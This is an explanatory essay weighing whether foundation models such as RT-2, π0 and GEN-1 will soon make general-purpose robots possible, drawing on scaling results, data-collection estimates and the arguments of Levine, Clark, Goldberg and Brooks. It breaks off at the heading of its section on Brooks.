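# Will foundation models soon give us general-purpose robots?

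## The claim and the robot models it was built on

A general-purpose robot is a machine that can do many kinds of physical work in places that nobody has arranged for it. Engineers have wanted one for decades but have mostly built factory arms that repeat a scripted movement or household machines that do a single job, such as robot vacuum cleaners. Since about 2022, several research groups and companies have tried an approach borrowed from the systems behind chatbots. They train a foundation model, a large neural network that learns from broad data and can then be adapted to many tasks, and have it output movements as well as text.

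Some AI researchers and commentators conclude that robots able to do general physical work may arrive sooner than most people expect. One of them is Jack Clark, who has followed the research for years in his newsletter, Import AI. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, so he has a commercial interest in the idea that general models keep gaining new abilities as they get larger.

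The thesis has a weak and a strong form, which are easily confused. The weak form is that a single model can handle many objects, places and robots, and will eventually outperform models built for one job. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, argues for this by analogy with language, where general models overtook earlier specialized systems. The strong form is that useful general-purpose robots will be at work within a few years. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave 2030 as his median estimate for robots that run a household entirely on their own. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Ken Goldberg expect a longer wait.

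The weak form of the claim could be true even if the strong form is false. A robot that succeeds at six out of ten unfamiliar requests is good evidence that the method generalizes, but few people would trust that robot to handle their dishes.

### Why robots stayed specialists

A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. In the work discussed here, the policy is a neural network that usually learns by imitation. A person steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Each recorded attempt at a task is called a trajectory. With enough trajectories of a robot opening a particular drawer, the network will usually learn to open that drawer.

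Clark (2026) points out in *Import AI 466* that industrial robots succeeded because they work in tight, scripted settings where they never need to cope with anything new. Learned policies were also confined to narrow settings for a long time. Padalkar, Pooley and colleagues (2023), in *Open X-Embodiment*, describe the conventional practice as training a separate model for every application, every robot and even every environment.

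Language models got past that stage because the web holds enormous quantities of text and pictures. Nothing comparable exists for robot movements. Chebotar and Yu (2023) wrote in *RT-2*, a Google DeepMind announcement, that to become as competent as models trained on the web, robots would have to collect data first-hand "across every object, environment, task, and situation". The variety of robots makes the shortage worse. Recordings from one embodiment, meaning a particular robot body with its own joints, grippers and sensors, do not transfer neatly to other bodies, because the same command can cause different motions.

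Whether a robot "generalizes" is therefore too loose a question. A policy can succeed in conditions absent from its training in at least five ways, and success in one of them implies little about the others:

- with a new object, such as a toy octopus after training on drinks cans;
- in a new place, such as an office desk after training in a kitchen;
- at a new task, where the movement is familiar but the instruction is not, such as pushing a can onto a picture of a heart;
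- with a new movement, such as wiping or folding after training on picking up and putting down;
- in a new embodiment, such as a different arm.

### RT-2: movements written as text

Before 2023, people generally used language models in robots as planners. The model broke a request into steps, such as picking up one object and placing it somewhere, and separate low-level controllers carried them out. Those controllers did not benefit from the model's web training. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) removed this division in Google DeepMind's *RT-2*. They trained a vision-language model (VLM), which learns from images and text and answers in text, to output the robot's movements directly, and named the result a vision-language-action model (VLA).

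The robot was an arm on a mobile base, and eight numbers described each of its actions. One number signals whether the task is finished. Three give the distance to shift the gripper along each axis, three give the rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper extends. Apart from the stop signal, each number varies continuously within some range, and the team cut every range into 256 equal steps. For a value v between v_min and v_max, the step number is

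k = floor( 256 × (v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min) ),

with the very top of the range going into step 255. The model then outputs k as a token, the unit in which language models read and write. PaLI-X, one of the two VLMs, already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so step 136 simply became "136". PaLM-E had no such convenience, and the team overwrote its 256 least-used tokens.

One example in the paper pairs the instruction "I'm hungry", and a plan to pick up a chocolate bar, with the string 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. The paper gives no physical ranges, so suppose that each position axis runs from −10 to +10 centimetres and that the rotation ranges are also symmetric around zero. A position step is then 20/256 of a centimetre, or about 0.8 millimetres. Taking the middle of each step, the string decodes like this:

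- 1 fills the stop slot, and since the paper's examples of robots in mid-task all begin with 1, it presumably means "carry on";
- 128, 124 and 136 shift the gripper by +0.4, −2.7 and +6.6 millimetres along the three axes;
- 121, 158 and 111 rotate it by about −5%, +24% and −13% of the largest turn available;
- 255 sets the gripper to one end of its travel.

The arm makes this small movement, the camera takes another picture, and the model outputs another eight numbers. The largest version had 55 billion parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), far too many for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and sent the robot commands over a network one to three times a second.

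Once actions are text, the network can learn to predict them the same way it learned to predict words. Each robot example consists of a camera image, a question asking what action the robot should take for a given task, and the correct string as the answer. The network learns to predict each token from the image, the instruction and the preceding tokens. The robot examples came from 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen and covered seven skills, including picking things up, knocking them over and opening drawers. Because a network trained only on these examples can lose what it learned from the web, the team mixed the original web images and text back in. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two-thirds for PaLM-E.

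Brohan and colleagues then ran about 6,000 trials. On tasks from the training set, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, Google's earlier and much smaller robot model, succeeding 91% to 93% of the time against 92%. With new objects, new backgrounds and new places, RT-2 averaged 62%, against 32% for RT-1. Results varied widely by setting. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 succeeded 63% of the time at an unfamiliar kitchen sink but only 35% at an office desk with monitors and stationery on it, where RT-1 got 14%.

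The team's own comparisons suggest that the gain came from the web data and not just from the network's size. A 5-billion-parameter network trained from scratch reached 9% in unfamiliar conditions. The same network reached 42% when it started from the web-trained VLM and was then trained only on robot data, and 44% with mixed training. For the 55-billion-parameter network, mixed training raised the figure from 52% to a little over 60%. So most of the benefit came from starting with the web-trained VLM, and mixed training added a smaller amount.

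The most striking result came from tasks that no robot example contained, such as moving an apple to the number 3 or a can to a photograph of Taylor Swift. The better version of RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for RT-1. Google DeepMind was testing its own model, but it ran the competing models one after another in the same conditions.

Web pictures and text helped RT-2 work out what to pick up and where to put it, but Brohan and colleagues acknowledge that "the robot does not acquire any ability to perform new motions" from this data. They blame the narrow range of skills in their robot recordings. RT-2 did badly at wiping with a towel, folding one, and grasping an object by its handle. In a related set-up where the robot pushes things around a table, the model correctly went for the pen, which then rolled off the edge.

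### Pooling the world's robot data

If movements have to be learned from robot recordings, one remedy is to gather more recordings. No single laboratory had enough, and in October 2023 a collaboration led by Google DeepMind released a dataset pooled from 34 laboratories. The dataset, Open X-Embodiment, combines 60 existing datasets into more than a million recorded trajectories from 22 types of robot, including single arms, two-armed robots and four-legged robots. But most of the skills are still variations on picking up and placing objects.

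The team did surprisingly little to reconcile the differences between the robots. They chose one camera view per dataset, converted every action into seven numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening, and rescaled those numbers separately for each dataset. They did not align the coordinate frames, so the same output can produce different motions on different robots. The network presumably has to infer from the image which arm it is moving.

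Padalkar and colleagues then trained RT-1 and RT-2 again on pooled data and named the results RT-1-X and RT-2-X. This training used data from only nine of the 22 robot types, because data from the rest was added to the dataset later. They ran a total of 3,600 trials on six robots.

Laboratories with little data gained the most. In five such set-ups RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own model four times, and its average success rate was 50% higher (in relative terms, not percentage points). Where a robot already had plenty of data of its own, pooling made the small model worse:

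| Robot and test site | RT-1, that robot's data only | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

Padalkar and colleagues interpret this as underfitting, meaning that a network of 35 million parameters is too small to absorb such a varied collection. The 55-billion-parameter RT-2-X avoided the loss, but it clearly beat the single-robot RT-1 at only one of the three sites, Stanford. RT-2-X also had web training, which RT-1 lacked, so these numbers don't show how much of that gain came from pooling.

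A better-controlled experiment tested skills that one robot could only have learned from another's data. The team gave the Google robot tasks that occur in the WidowX recordings but not in its own. RT-2, trained on the Google robot's data, succeeded 27.3% of the time. RT-2-X succeeded 75.8% of the time, but its success rate fell to 42.8% when the team removed the WidowX recordings from the training data. This is good evidence that data from one robot can help another. The skills were modest, though. Typical tasks were to move an apple between a can and a cup, or to put it on a cloth rather than near it, so the robot mostly gained precision in placing objects.

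Pooling data did not improve performance on unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and places, where RT-2-X scored 61% and RT-2 scored 62%. The team also did not test whether the models generalize to robots absent from the training data.

### How Clark got from datasets to a forecast

In January, Clark (2023) introduced RT-1 in *Import AI 313* as "one foundation model for hundreds of tasks". That October, in *Import AI 343*, he summed up the lesson of Open X-Embodiment as "more data + big models = capability expansion" and compared AI development to a chemical process, in which the right data and a large enough network react to give more than the sum of the parts. He also credited the models trained on the pooled data with surprisingly good generalization outside their training conditions, which fits the results for borrowed skills but not those for unfamiliar objects and places, where there was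 no measured gain.

Clark turned the rule into a prediction on 11 March 2024, writing in *Import AI 364* that robots were about to get really good "counterintuitively quickly". He based this on a University of California, Berkeley, paper, *Humanoid Locomotion as Next Token Prediction*. By his account, the Berkeley researchers treated walking as a language, training a network to predict what comes next in a stream of sensor readings and motor commands. They trained it on tens of thousands of ten-second walking trajectories from a simulator, motion-capture recordings of people, and human movements that software had extracted from YouTube videos. The network then controlled a two-legged Digit robot as it walked around San Francisco, over concrete, tiles and sanded roads. The robot's error in following its intended path fell as the researchers added trajectories and enlarged the network. Clark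 saw in this the first hints of a scaling law for robots, a measured formula for how error falls as data, model size or computation grows.

The result is impressive, but it is about walking. A simulator can generate thousands of walking trajectories, and a walking robot does not have to grasp objects like the towels, handles and rolling pens that RT-2 had struggled with. Clark's most confident sentence in that issue was about two-legged robots, but his headline was about robots in general. Comparable measurements for object handling came only later.

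Two weeks later, Clark repeated the claim with more relevant support in *Import AI 366*. He described DROID, a dataset that 18 laboratories recorded over a year by teleoperating the same model of arm in kitchens, bedrooms, offices and laundry rooms. It holds 76,000 trajectories from 564 scenes in 52 buildings, about 350 hours of data. Policies trained on it did 20% better on average than those trained on existing large datasets, and training on a subset with more varied scenes gave better results in unfamiliar conditions. Clark likened the moment to computer vision in the early 2010s, when a few large datasets met simple neural methods. DROID does concern object handling, and its results support the idea that varied data helps, but a 20% gain on one type of arm is little help in predicting how soon a robot will be useful.

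Clark became more cautious when he considered household robots. In November 2024 he wrote about π0, a model that Physical Intelligence had trained on data from eight robots and that could empty a dryer, fold shirts and put eggs in a carton. In Import AI (2024), issue 392, he called the progress impressive but asked how the robot would cope with jam all over its grippers, or with his toddler taking forks out of the dishwasher as it unloaded. He expected robust, useful household robots by the end of the decade, and said he would be very surprised to see any at scale in homes before the start of 2027. This forecast puts dates on the strong form of the thesis, and is much more measured than "counterintuitively quickly".

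In March 2025, Clark wrote in *Import AI 402* that robotics was in its "GPT2-era", a reference to the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. His reasons were economic. Robot models were still cheap to train and earned almost nothing, so companies could afford to publish them, as Physical Intelligence had just done with π0, and outsiders could experiment freely. Readers who know what followed GPT-2 may also take the comparison as a promise of rapid improvement, but that was not among the reasons he gave.

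By the summer of 2026 his statements had become conditional. In *Import AI 463*, Clark (2026) reported on ENPIRE, an NVIDIA system in which coding agents (language models that write and run programs) train robot policies by trial and error on real arms. The agents reached 99% success on tasks such as cutting a zip tie, but he judged the examples "suggestive at best". He also noted that the method needs software to score each attempt and reset the scene, which is harder for more complicated tasks. A month later he discussed the home-robot company Sunday, which says a larger pretrained model lets its robots fold laundry in homes they have not seen. He concluded, "if we solve generalization, expect robotics to take off". His forecast points in the same direction as in 2023, but it now depends on solving generalization, which he once described as something that emerges from data and scale.

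The same July issue covered an Anthropic experiment with a four-legged robot. In August 2025 the company's Claude model could not do the tasks at all, and people working with its help needed 181 minutes. In May 2026 a newer Claude, working alone, finished all but one of the tasks in under ten minutes. It failed to return a ball it had hit to its starting position. Anthropic attributes the improvement to general scaling, with no concerted effort on robotics. Clark, whose company was testing its own product, took the result as a sign that smarter general models might lead to more capable robots.

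## The case that general-purpose robots are close

Clark's forecast now depends on someone solving generalization. Levine and other optimists expect work already under way to provide most of the solution. Their case has four premises: more robot data keeps improving the models, progress in language models carries over to robots, robots are getting cheap, and robots good enough to sell will start a data flywheel. In the flywheel, working robots record data that improves the model, and the better model allows more robots to be put to work. This premise matters most for when general-purpose robots arrive, because without the flywheel someone has to pay for every hour of training data.

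### More robot data keeps helping

The hints of a scaling law that excited Clark in 2024 were about walking. Three companies have since measured how extra data affects object handling, though not all in the same way. The easier method is to compare the movements a model predicts with what a person did in recordings held back from training. The harder one is to run the model on a real robot and count finished tasks. Prediction error can fall without the robot finishing any more tasks, because it is an average that counts errors in all movements equally. An error of two millimetres is harmless while the robot reaches across a table but may knock over a cup at the moment of contact.

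Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, measured how task completion changed with more training data. Their model, LingBot-VLA, comes from the robotics company Robbyant and was trained on about 20,000 hours of teleoperation on nine types of two-armed robot. They trained versions on between 3,000 and 20,000 hours and tested them on 25 tasks with three robots. Success rates rose throughout that range, with no sign of levelling off, but they were low. On the full benchmark of 100 tabletop tasks, LingBot-VLA succeeded in about 17% of its attempts within the three-minute limit, even after fine-tuning on 130 demonstrations of each task. The best rival, Physical Intelligence's π0.5, succeeded in 13%.

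*Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, released in July 2026, measures how more data affects both prediction error and success on real tasks. Most of its data came without robots, from people carrying handheld grippers fitted with cameras through homes, shops, offices and factories. The full collection exceeds 100,000 hours, but Xiaomi's researchers ran short of computing budget and tested the effect of data only up to 20,000 hours. Prediction error fell with each increase. They then gave every version of the model the same further training on robot data and had it put away shoes, pack bags, organize tables and tidy sofas, in places and with objects absent from training. The version trained without handheld-gripper data succeeded 26% of the time, compared with 53% for the version with 2,500 hours and 75% for the one with 20,000. Since the versions differed only in the amount of handheld-gripper data, this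 is the cleanest evidence for the premise.

The usual way to describe such gains is a power law. For an amount of data D, the error is

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α,

where D_c is a constant and the exponent α sets how fast the error falls. Every doubling of the data divides the error by the same factor, 2^α. OpenAI researchers fitted this formula to language models in 2020 and found an α of about 0.095 for data. Since 2^0.095 is about 1.07, twice as much text lowers the error by about 6%, and halving the error takes roughly 1,500 times as much text.

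Xiaomi's researchers published no exponent for task success, but their results imply one. Failures fell from 47% to 25% while the data grew eightfold, so

α = ln(47/25) / ln 8 ≈ 0.3.

Each doubling should then remove about 19% of the remaining failures, and the last doubling they tested did, cutting the failure rate from 31% to 25%. (Failed tasks and prediction error are different quantities, so this doesn't mean that robots learn faster than chatbots.) If the trend continued, getting failures down to 10% would take about 400,000 hours, which is within reach, but getting them down to 1% would take about 800 million hours. A trend fitted to one company's four tasks may well stop holding long before then. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* finds that power laws appear in imitation learning but that their coefficients depend heavily on the task and the network's design,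 which is a reason not to apply this trend to other systems.

Generalist, a robotics start-up, reports 99% success with far less data than that. In November 2025 it had 270,000 hours of recordings and was adding 10,000 a week. The scaling law in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* has the same form as the formula above and predicts the error in a model's next movement. That error fell on all 16 sets of tasks as the data grew. Success rates also rose in blind comparisons on real robots. Models with a billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with six or seven billion kept improving. The variety and quality of the data mattered more than its volume.

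By April 2026 the collection had passed 500,000 hours, all of it from people wearing recording devices. Generalist's *GEN-1* gives success rates for three jobs, with about an hour of robot data to teach the new model each one:

| Task | GEN-0 design, no pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing a robot vacuum | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |
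| Average | 19% | 64% | 99% |

The step from 19% to 64% is good evidence for the premise, because it compares the same design with and without pretraining. The step from 64% to 99% is much weaker evidence. The data less than doubled, and at the rate implied by Xiaomi's results, even a full doubling would have cut failures only from 36% to about 29%, but Generalist cut them to 1%. It had also changed its training algorithms, used more computation, let the robots learn from their own practice and altered how the model runs, so much of the gain probably came from those changes. That is hardly bad news for optimists, but it means nobody can predict the next gain from the amount of data alone.

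These are also repetitive jobs, such as folding 200 boxes in a row. Generalist says that other tasks it tried have not reached 99%, and that some would need a higher rate to be useful. A successor, described in Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, learns short tasks from minutes of data, but performs them less reliably.

So more data does help robots handle objects, in practice as well as in theory. Goldberg raises a harder objection, about how much data exists and how long the rest would take to collect.

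### Robots inherit progress in language models

RT-2's success with unfamiliar objects came mostly from its vision-language model, which was trained on web data, and many robot models are still built on vision-language models. Physical Intelligence builds on Gemma, a language model that Google releases for free. If better language models make better robots, robot companies benefit from the enormous sums spent on chatbots without having to spend that money themselves.

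Levine thinks common sense is the most useful thing robots gain from foundation models. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that a robot can't learn everything by making mistakes, and that language models can now make reasonable guesses about situations a robot has never met. A model shown a sign warning of a slippery floor, for example, can work out what might happen to somebody who walks there. He said that five years earlier nobody knew how to give a machine that ability.

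In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), some of whom work at the robot company Galbot, tested how much a larger vision-language model (VLM) helps with robot control. They took VLMs of 2, 8, 32 and 552 billion parameters, froze them, and attached the same untrained network to each. They then trained only this network, using robot demonstrations, to turn the VLM's internal representation of the scene into movements. The largest VLM, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is fast enough for control because it uses only a fraction of its parameters at a time, but it needs four data-centre GPUs, while the others need one each.

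A real two-armed robot had to pick up a phone charger with one arm, pass it to the other, and plug it into a power strip. The team tested the smallest and largest VLMs, along with the VLM from π0.5, which is small but has already trained on a lot of robot data. In the shifted layouts, they moved or turned the charger, or moved the power strip, beyond most of the training positions.

| VLM | Usual layouts | Shifted layouts | Median time to insert the plug |
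|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 4 of 10 | 5 of 15 | 86 seconds |
| π0.5's, with robot training | 8 of 10 | 7 of 15 | 81 seconds |
| 552 billion parameters | 9 of 10 | 8 of 15 | 58 seconds |

All the failures in the usual layouts happened while the robot was inserting the plug. The language model's knowledge seems to have helped with fine positioning, which is surprising because one would expect it to help with understanding the request. The smallest and largest models also had similar prediction errors on held-back recordings, so anyone relying on that measure would have missed the difference.

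With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 4 successes against 9 about 6% of the time if the smallest and largest models were equally good. The largest model succeeded only once more than π0.5's much smaller one, so robot data appears to improve performance nearly as much as a giant VLM does.

The simulated tests are larger, and scores in them don't rise smoothly with model size. In unfamiliar simulated kitchens, with 100 demonstrations per task, the models from 2 to 32 billion parameters all scored between 43% and 46%, and the 552-billion one scored 55%. But that model comes from a different family and takes in more than twice as many tokens per observation, so its lead may have little to do with its number of parameters. Size has a clearer effect when demonstrations are scarce. In one set of simulated tasks with ten demonstrations each, three models from a single family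 scored 55%, 70% and 83% as they grew from 2 to 32 billion parameters, and the DeepSeek model scored 88%. With 50 demonstrations, the 32-billion model caught up with it. Needing a fifth as many demonstrations would save a lot of money for a company that has to pay people to record them.

Xiaomi's tests on real robots support the same conclusion. In *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, success in unfamiliar places rose from 61% to 75% and then 79% as the model grew from about 2.6 to 5 and then 10 billion parameters, most of them in the vision-language model.

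GEN-1, which has some of the best reliability figures of any robot model, does not fit this premise easily. Generalist's *Beyond World Models* describes it as "a model trained from scratch" on physical interaction, with no design choices carried over from systems others had built for other purposes. Borrowed language models are evidently not essential for folding boxes. They may matter more when a robot has to make sense of an unfamiliar kitchen, which is closer to what RT-2 and Levine's floor-sign example address. But the two leading approaches disagree on this point, and if Generalist is right, robots will inherit less from chatbots than most optimists assume.

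### Hardware is getting cheap

Robot arms have become much cheaper, Levine said on the Dwarkesh Podcast. When he started in robotics in 2014, he used a PR2, a two-armed research robot that cost $400,000. The arms he bought for his Berkeley laboratory cost $30,000 each. By 2025 Physical Intelligence was paying about $3,000 an arm and thought manufacturers could get well below that. Because the PR2 is a complete robot, the fair comparison is between the individual arms, whose price fell tenfold.

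Robot prices have kept falling. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026), the launch announcement of a start-up that sells access to a robot model, puts a capable two-arm set-up at $2,000 in October 2026. It also lists seven robots with wheels, two arms and grippers for under $15,000. Almost no such robots were on sale at that price a year earlier.

Much of the improvement in robot hardware came from other industries, and Brooks, the best-known sceptic, agrees. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, Brooks (2025) credits smartphones with cheap cameras and motion sensors, electric scooters with strong motors and batteries, and household appliances with three-dollar processors more powerful than the main computers of robots from fifteen years ago. Levine adds that software can also lower hardware costs, because an arm that corrects itself using visual feedback can use cheaper parts than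 a factory arm, which repeats its movements without such feedback and so has to be very precise.

In his May 2025 essay, *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks argues that robot prices can't fall as far as computer chip prices have. The technology blogger Irving Wladawsky-Berger quotes the central passage, in which Brooks rules out the exponential price falls seen in computing for machines "doing real work with real payloads", because a machine that has to lift a box needs the size and strength to lift it. Brooks allows that today's machines may be about four times larger than the job requires, and so might ultimately become four times cheaper.

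He is probably right that robots will never follow the price curve of chips, but the optimists' case doesn't depend on that. The tenfold fall Levine describes came from mass production and looser requirements, neither of which involves shrinking the machine. Suppose a $15,000 robot works 2,000 hours a year and lasts three years. Its purchase price comes to $2.50 an hour, less than the $3 an hour Dream Labs charges at minimum for its model. Three years of steady work is a generous assumption for a machine this cheap, and Levine names reliability alongside cost as his main hardware worry. But if such a robot could do an hour's useful work in an hour, its price would not be the obstacle.

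### Robots at work will train their successors

Levine expects companies to release limited but useful robots that improve from what they record on the job, rather than a finished household robot to come out of a laboratory. Asked on Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 when robots would run a household, he talked instead about when this cycle of use and improvement would start. He said it "could be very soon", and hoped that within one or two years a robot would be doing a job somebody actually wanted done.

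That is why Levine thinks robots can earn money before they are general. The narrower the job, the sooner a robot can do it well enough, and its owner can widen the job as the robot improves. He compares this to coding assistants, which began by finishing a line or a function and later took on most of a routine change to a program. A robot might start by making coffee and eventually run the coffee shop. In the meantime, people would work alongside it, and their help would also provide training data. While developing π0.5, his team found that once the model was competent enough, they could improve it just by standing next to the robot and telling it what to do next, such as putting the cup in the sink.

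The slow rollout of self-driving cars is the obvious objection to the claim that general-purpose robots are close. Google began its project in 2009 and convincing demonstrations followed within a few years, but wide deployment took more than a decade. Levine grants that handling objects is in some ways much harder than driving, but he thinks robots will spread faster, partly because machine vision now copes with unfamiliar scenes far better than it did in 2009, and partly because mistakes do less harm. A robot that botches a T-shirt can detect the mistake, fold the shirt again and learn from both attempts, whereas a car can't learn much by crashing. This argument works for laundry and dishes, but it is not reassuring for robots that handle boiling water or look after a frail parent, and Levine accepts that some physical work is as safety-critical as driving.

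Levine's household forecast is for a demanding job, in which the owner asks for dinner at six and clean laundry on Saturdays and the robot carries on for six months or a year. He first said only that this was "single-digit" years away. When the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pressed him for a number, he settled on five, which is the source of the 2030 estimate. He said that the estimate assumes some luck, and that the field has roughly the right pieces but still has to combine them, which can be as hard as inventing new ones. He also has a financial interest in the forecast, because he has a company to fund and the flywheel is its business plan.

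Ryan Julian, who worked on robot foundation models at Google DeepMind, sees a problem with deploying robots on narrow tasks first. In ChinaTalk's *Why Robots are Coming*, he points out that a robot has to be useful enough to deploy before it can record any data. Even then, businesses make money by having many robots repeat one job, and a model learns little from the thousandth near-identical box. The model needs a few examples of each of a great many tasks, which is the most expensive kind of data to collect. Generalist's finding that variety matters more than volume supports his argument.

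Levine answers that a model trained on enough different behaviour starts to combine what it has learned. One of Physical Intelligence's laundry robots picked up two shirts by accident, and when the second got in the way, the robot put it back in the bin, which nobody had set out to teach it. It did the same when people dropped other things on the table. Another time a shopping bag tipped over and the robot stood it upright. These examples suggest that nobody will have to record every situation separately. But they are small corrections within a familiar job, and Julian's worry is about getting from one job to the next.

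Dream Labs proposes to get variety by selling to consumers, since every home is different and people will buy a robot that no company could justify financially. As evidence it cites the Microduck, a $399 robot from the AI company Hugging Face that sold more than 10,000 units in four days. But the Microduck is designed to be cute, and it waddles and roller-skates rather than doing chores. Its sales show that people will buy a cheap robot, but provide very little evidence about whether they would keep one that folds laundry badly.

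If useful robots sell, they would record very large amounts of data. Generalist was collecting 10,000 hours a week in late 2025, as much as 250 robots would record working 40-hour weeks. At that pace, ten thousand robots would match GEN-1's entire training collection in under nine days. Xiaomi's results imply that 99% success would take 800 million hours of data, which ten thousand robots would need 38 years to record and a million robots about five months. That assumes every hour improves the model as much as an hour of Xiaomi's varied recordings, and recordings of a million robots folding boxes would be far less useful per hour.

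## The case for a longer wait

The best-known sceptics expect capable robots to arrive, but later than the optimists do. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, expects learned models to produce general-purpose robots eventually. Rodney Brooks expects plenty of robots in fifteen years, though mostly ones built for particular jobs. Goldberg thinks robots have far too little data to learn from, while Brooks thinks the data they have is the wrong kind.

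Goldberg and Brooks both have companies that sell a different approach. Goldberg co-founded Jacobi Robotics and Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort parcels. Brooks's company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why he bothers when two-legged humanoids will take over most jobs within two years.

### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial in *Science Robotics*, Goldberg (2025) estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the training data for a large vision-language model. He credits the figure to a post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence. Robots need video paired with motor commands, and the largest such dataset he knew of held about one year. People collect this data by teleoperation, and eight hours of work gives only eight hours of data,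 as he told The Robot Report in *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025). At a year of data per year, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up.

A total of 100,000 years is about 876 million hours. Generalist had collected 500,000 hours, or 57 years, by April 2026, so its collection was about 1,750 times too small. This gap is much narrower than Goldberg's, partly because Generalist records people wearing devices rather than recording robots. How long it takes to close depends almost entirely on how fast the collection grows. The dates below are a simple extrapolation from Generalist's total, not a forecast by Goldberg or anyone else.

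| Growth after April 2026 | Time to reach 876 million hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, at 10,000 hours a week | about 1,700 years | around 3700 |
| Doubling every year | 10.8 years | early 2037 |
| Tenfold every year | 3.2 years | mid-2029 |

Generalist was adding 10,000 hours a week in November 2025, and its total five months later implies roughly the same pace. To close the gap by the end of 2030, the year of Levine's household forecast, its collection would have to grow about fivefold every year. Whether that happens depends mostly on money. If paying people to wear recording devices costs $20 an hour, 876 million hours would cost about $17.5 billion, which is a lot for a start-up but not for the AI industry.

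Goldberg considers two shortcuts, simulation and online video, and doubts both. Simulators work well for walking and backflips, but handling objects depends on friction and tiny deformations that nobody can model accurately. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but software can't reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images.

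The roboticist Chris Paxton is more hopeful. In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, he answers an earlier talk by Goldberg with his own estimate of how long it would take to collect 2 trillion tokens, the amount used to train the 2023 language model Llama 2. He assumes that a robot produces ten useful tokens per second, allows generously for wasted time, and gets 70,000 robot-years, or 70 years for a thousand robots. He then assumes that simulation and human video would each cut the time tenfold, which leaves 0.7 years, at a cost of perhaps a billion dollars.

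Paxton's estimate is weakest where it divides by ten twice. He assumes ten years of simulation and ten years of human video for every year of robot data. The project takes 0.7 years only if the two sources multiply each other's value, and Paxton admits that they may not. If they only add up, each year of robot data counts as 21 years and the project takes a little over three years, which is still far less than 100,000. Paxton also says that sufficiently varied tasks are very hard to get.

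Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models. Goldberg thinks they need more, because physical work is more complicated. Levine told the Dwarkesh Podcast that robots probably need as much experience as language models, but that robot data is hard to compare with internet data because successive moments of a robot recording are so alike. He estimated that Physical Intelligence's dataset was 10 to 100 times smaller than those used to train models on images and text. He cares more about how much data robots need before they can collect more by doing useful work, which could be far less than the total they will eventually need.

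Children complicate the argument for both sides. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can't Survive in the Real World* quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. That supports Goldberg if the amount of data is what matters. But the child has learned to handle a spoon within four years, not 100,000. This shows that reading time is a poor guide to how much practice a robot needs, though it doesn't refute Goldberg's estimate, because today's networks learn much less efficiently than children do.

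### Engineering first, or data first

Goldberg recommends what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". An engineer divides the job into modules, such as one that calculates which joint angles will put the gripper in a chosen place, and tests each module separately. Learned models handle the parts that are hard to specify by hand. The combination can be reliable enough to sell years before a purely learned system would be, and the robots then collect data while they earn money. Ambi's machines have sorted more than 100 million parcels this way and recorded 22 years of data in four years. They still drop a parcel a few times an hour, and a person helps.

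So Goldberg wants a flywheel too, and disagrees with Levine mainly about how to start it. Ryan Julian's objection to narrow deployments applies at least as strongly to Goldberg's plan, since 22 years of parcel-handling data contain very little about handling dishes. Goldberg expects robots to spread into neighbouring skills, as Ambi's did from sorting parcels to stacking them, but kitchen work is many such steps away. GEN-1's 99% success on three repetitive jobs also weakens the claim that learned models need the help Goldberg proposes to become reliable enough to sell.

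In May 2025 Goldberg moderated a debate on the question at a robotics conference in Atlanta. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published the debate alongside his editorial as *Data will solve robotics and automation*. Daniela Rus, Russ Tedrake and Animesh Garg argued for data. According to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Rus said that equations work in controlled settings but cannot capture a job like folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As the training data grew to cover more tasks, the robot began recovering from mistakes in ways that engineers once had to program by hand.

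Leslie Kaelbling, Aude Billard and Frank Park argued for mathematical models. "Without models, we risk systems that work, until they suddenly don't," Kaelbling said. Billard pointed out that robot data is scarce while the variety of tasks is endless, and said that robots, like students, need good examples, not just more of them. Park worried that a system that handles more than 99 percent of cases can still fail catastrophically in the rest.

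The debate sets out the arguments well but doesn't reliably show what the speakers believe. *Will Data Solve Robotics?* (2025), a roboticist's notes on the event, reports that the speakers defended assigned sides before moving towards their own opinions, and that all six respect hybrid approaches. Even Tedrake, who argued for data, said that solving robotics "may take decades". Paxton, who used to favour modular methods, came away thinking that data would solve robotics eventually. He adds in *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* that teleoperation will stop being enough and robots will have to collect data for themselves.

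### Brooks's argument from touch

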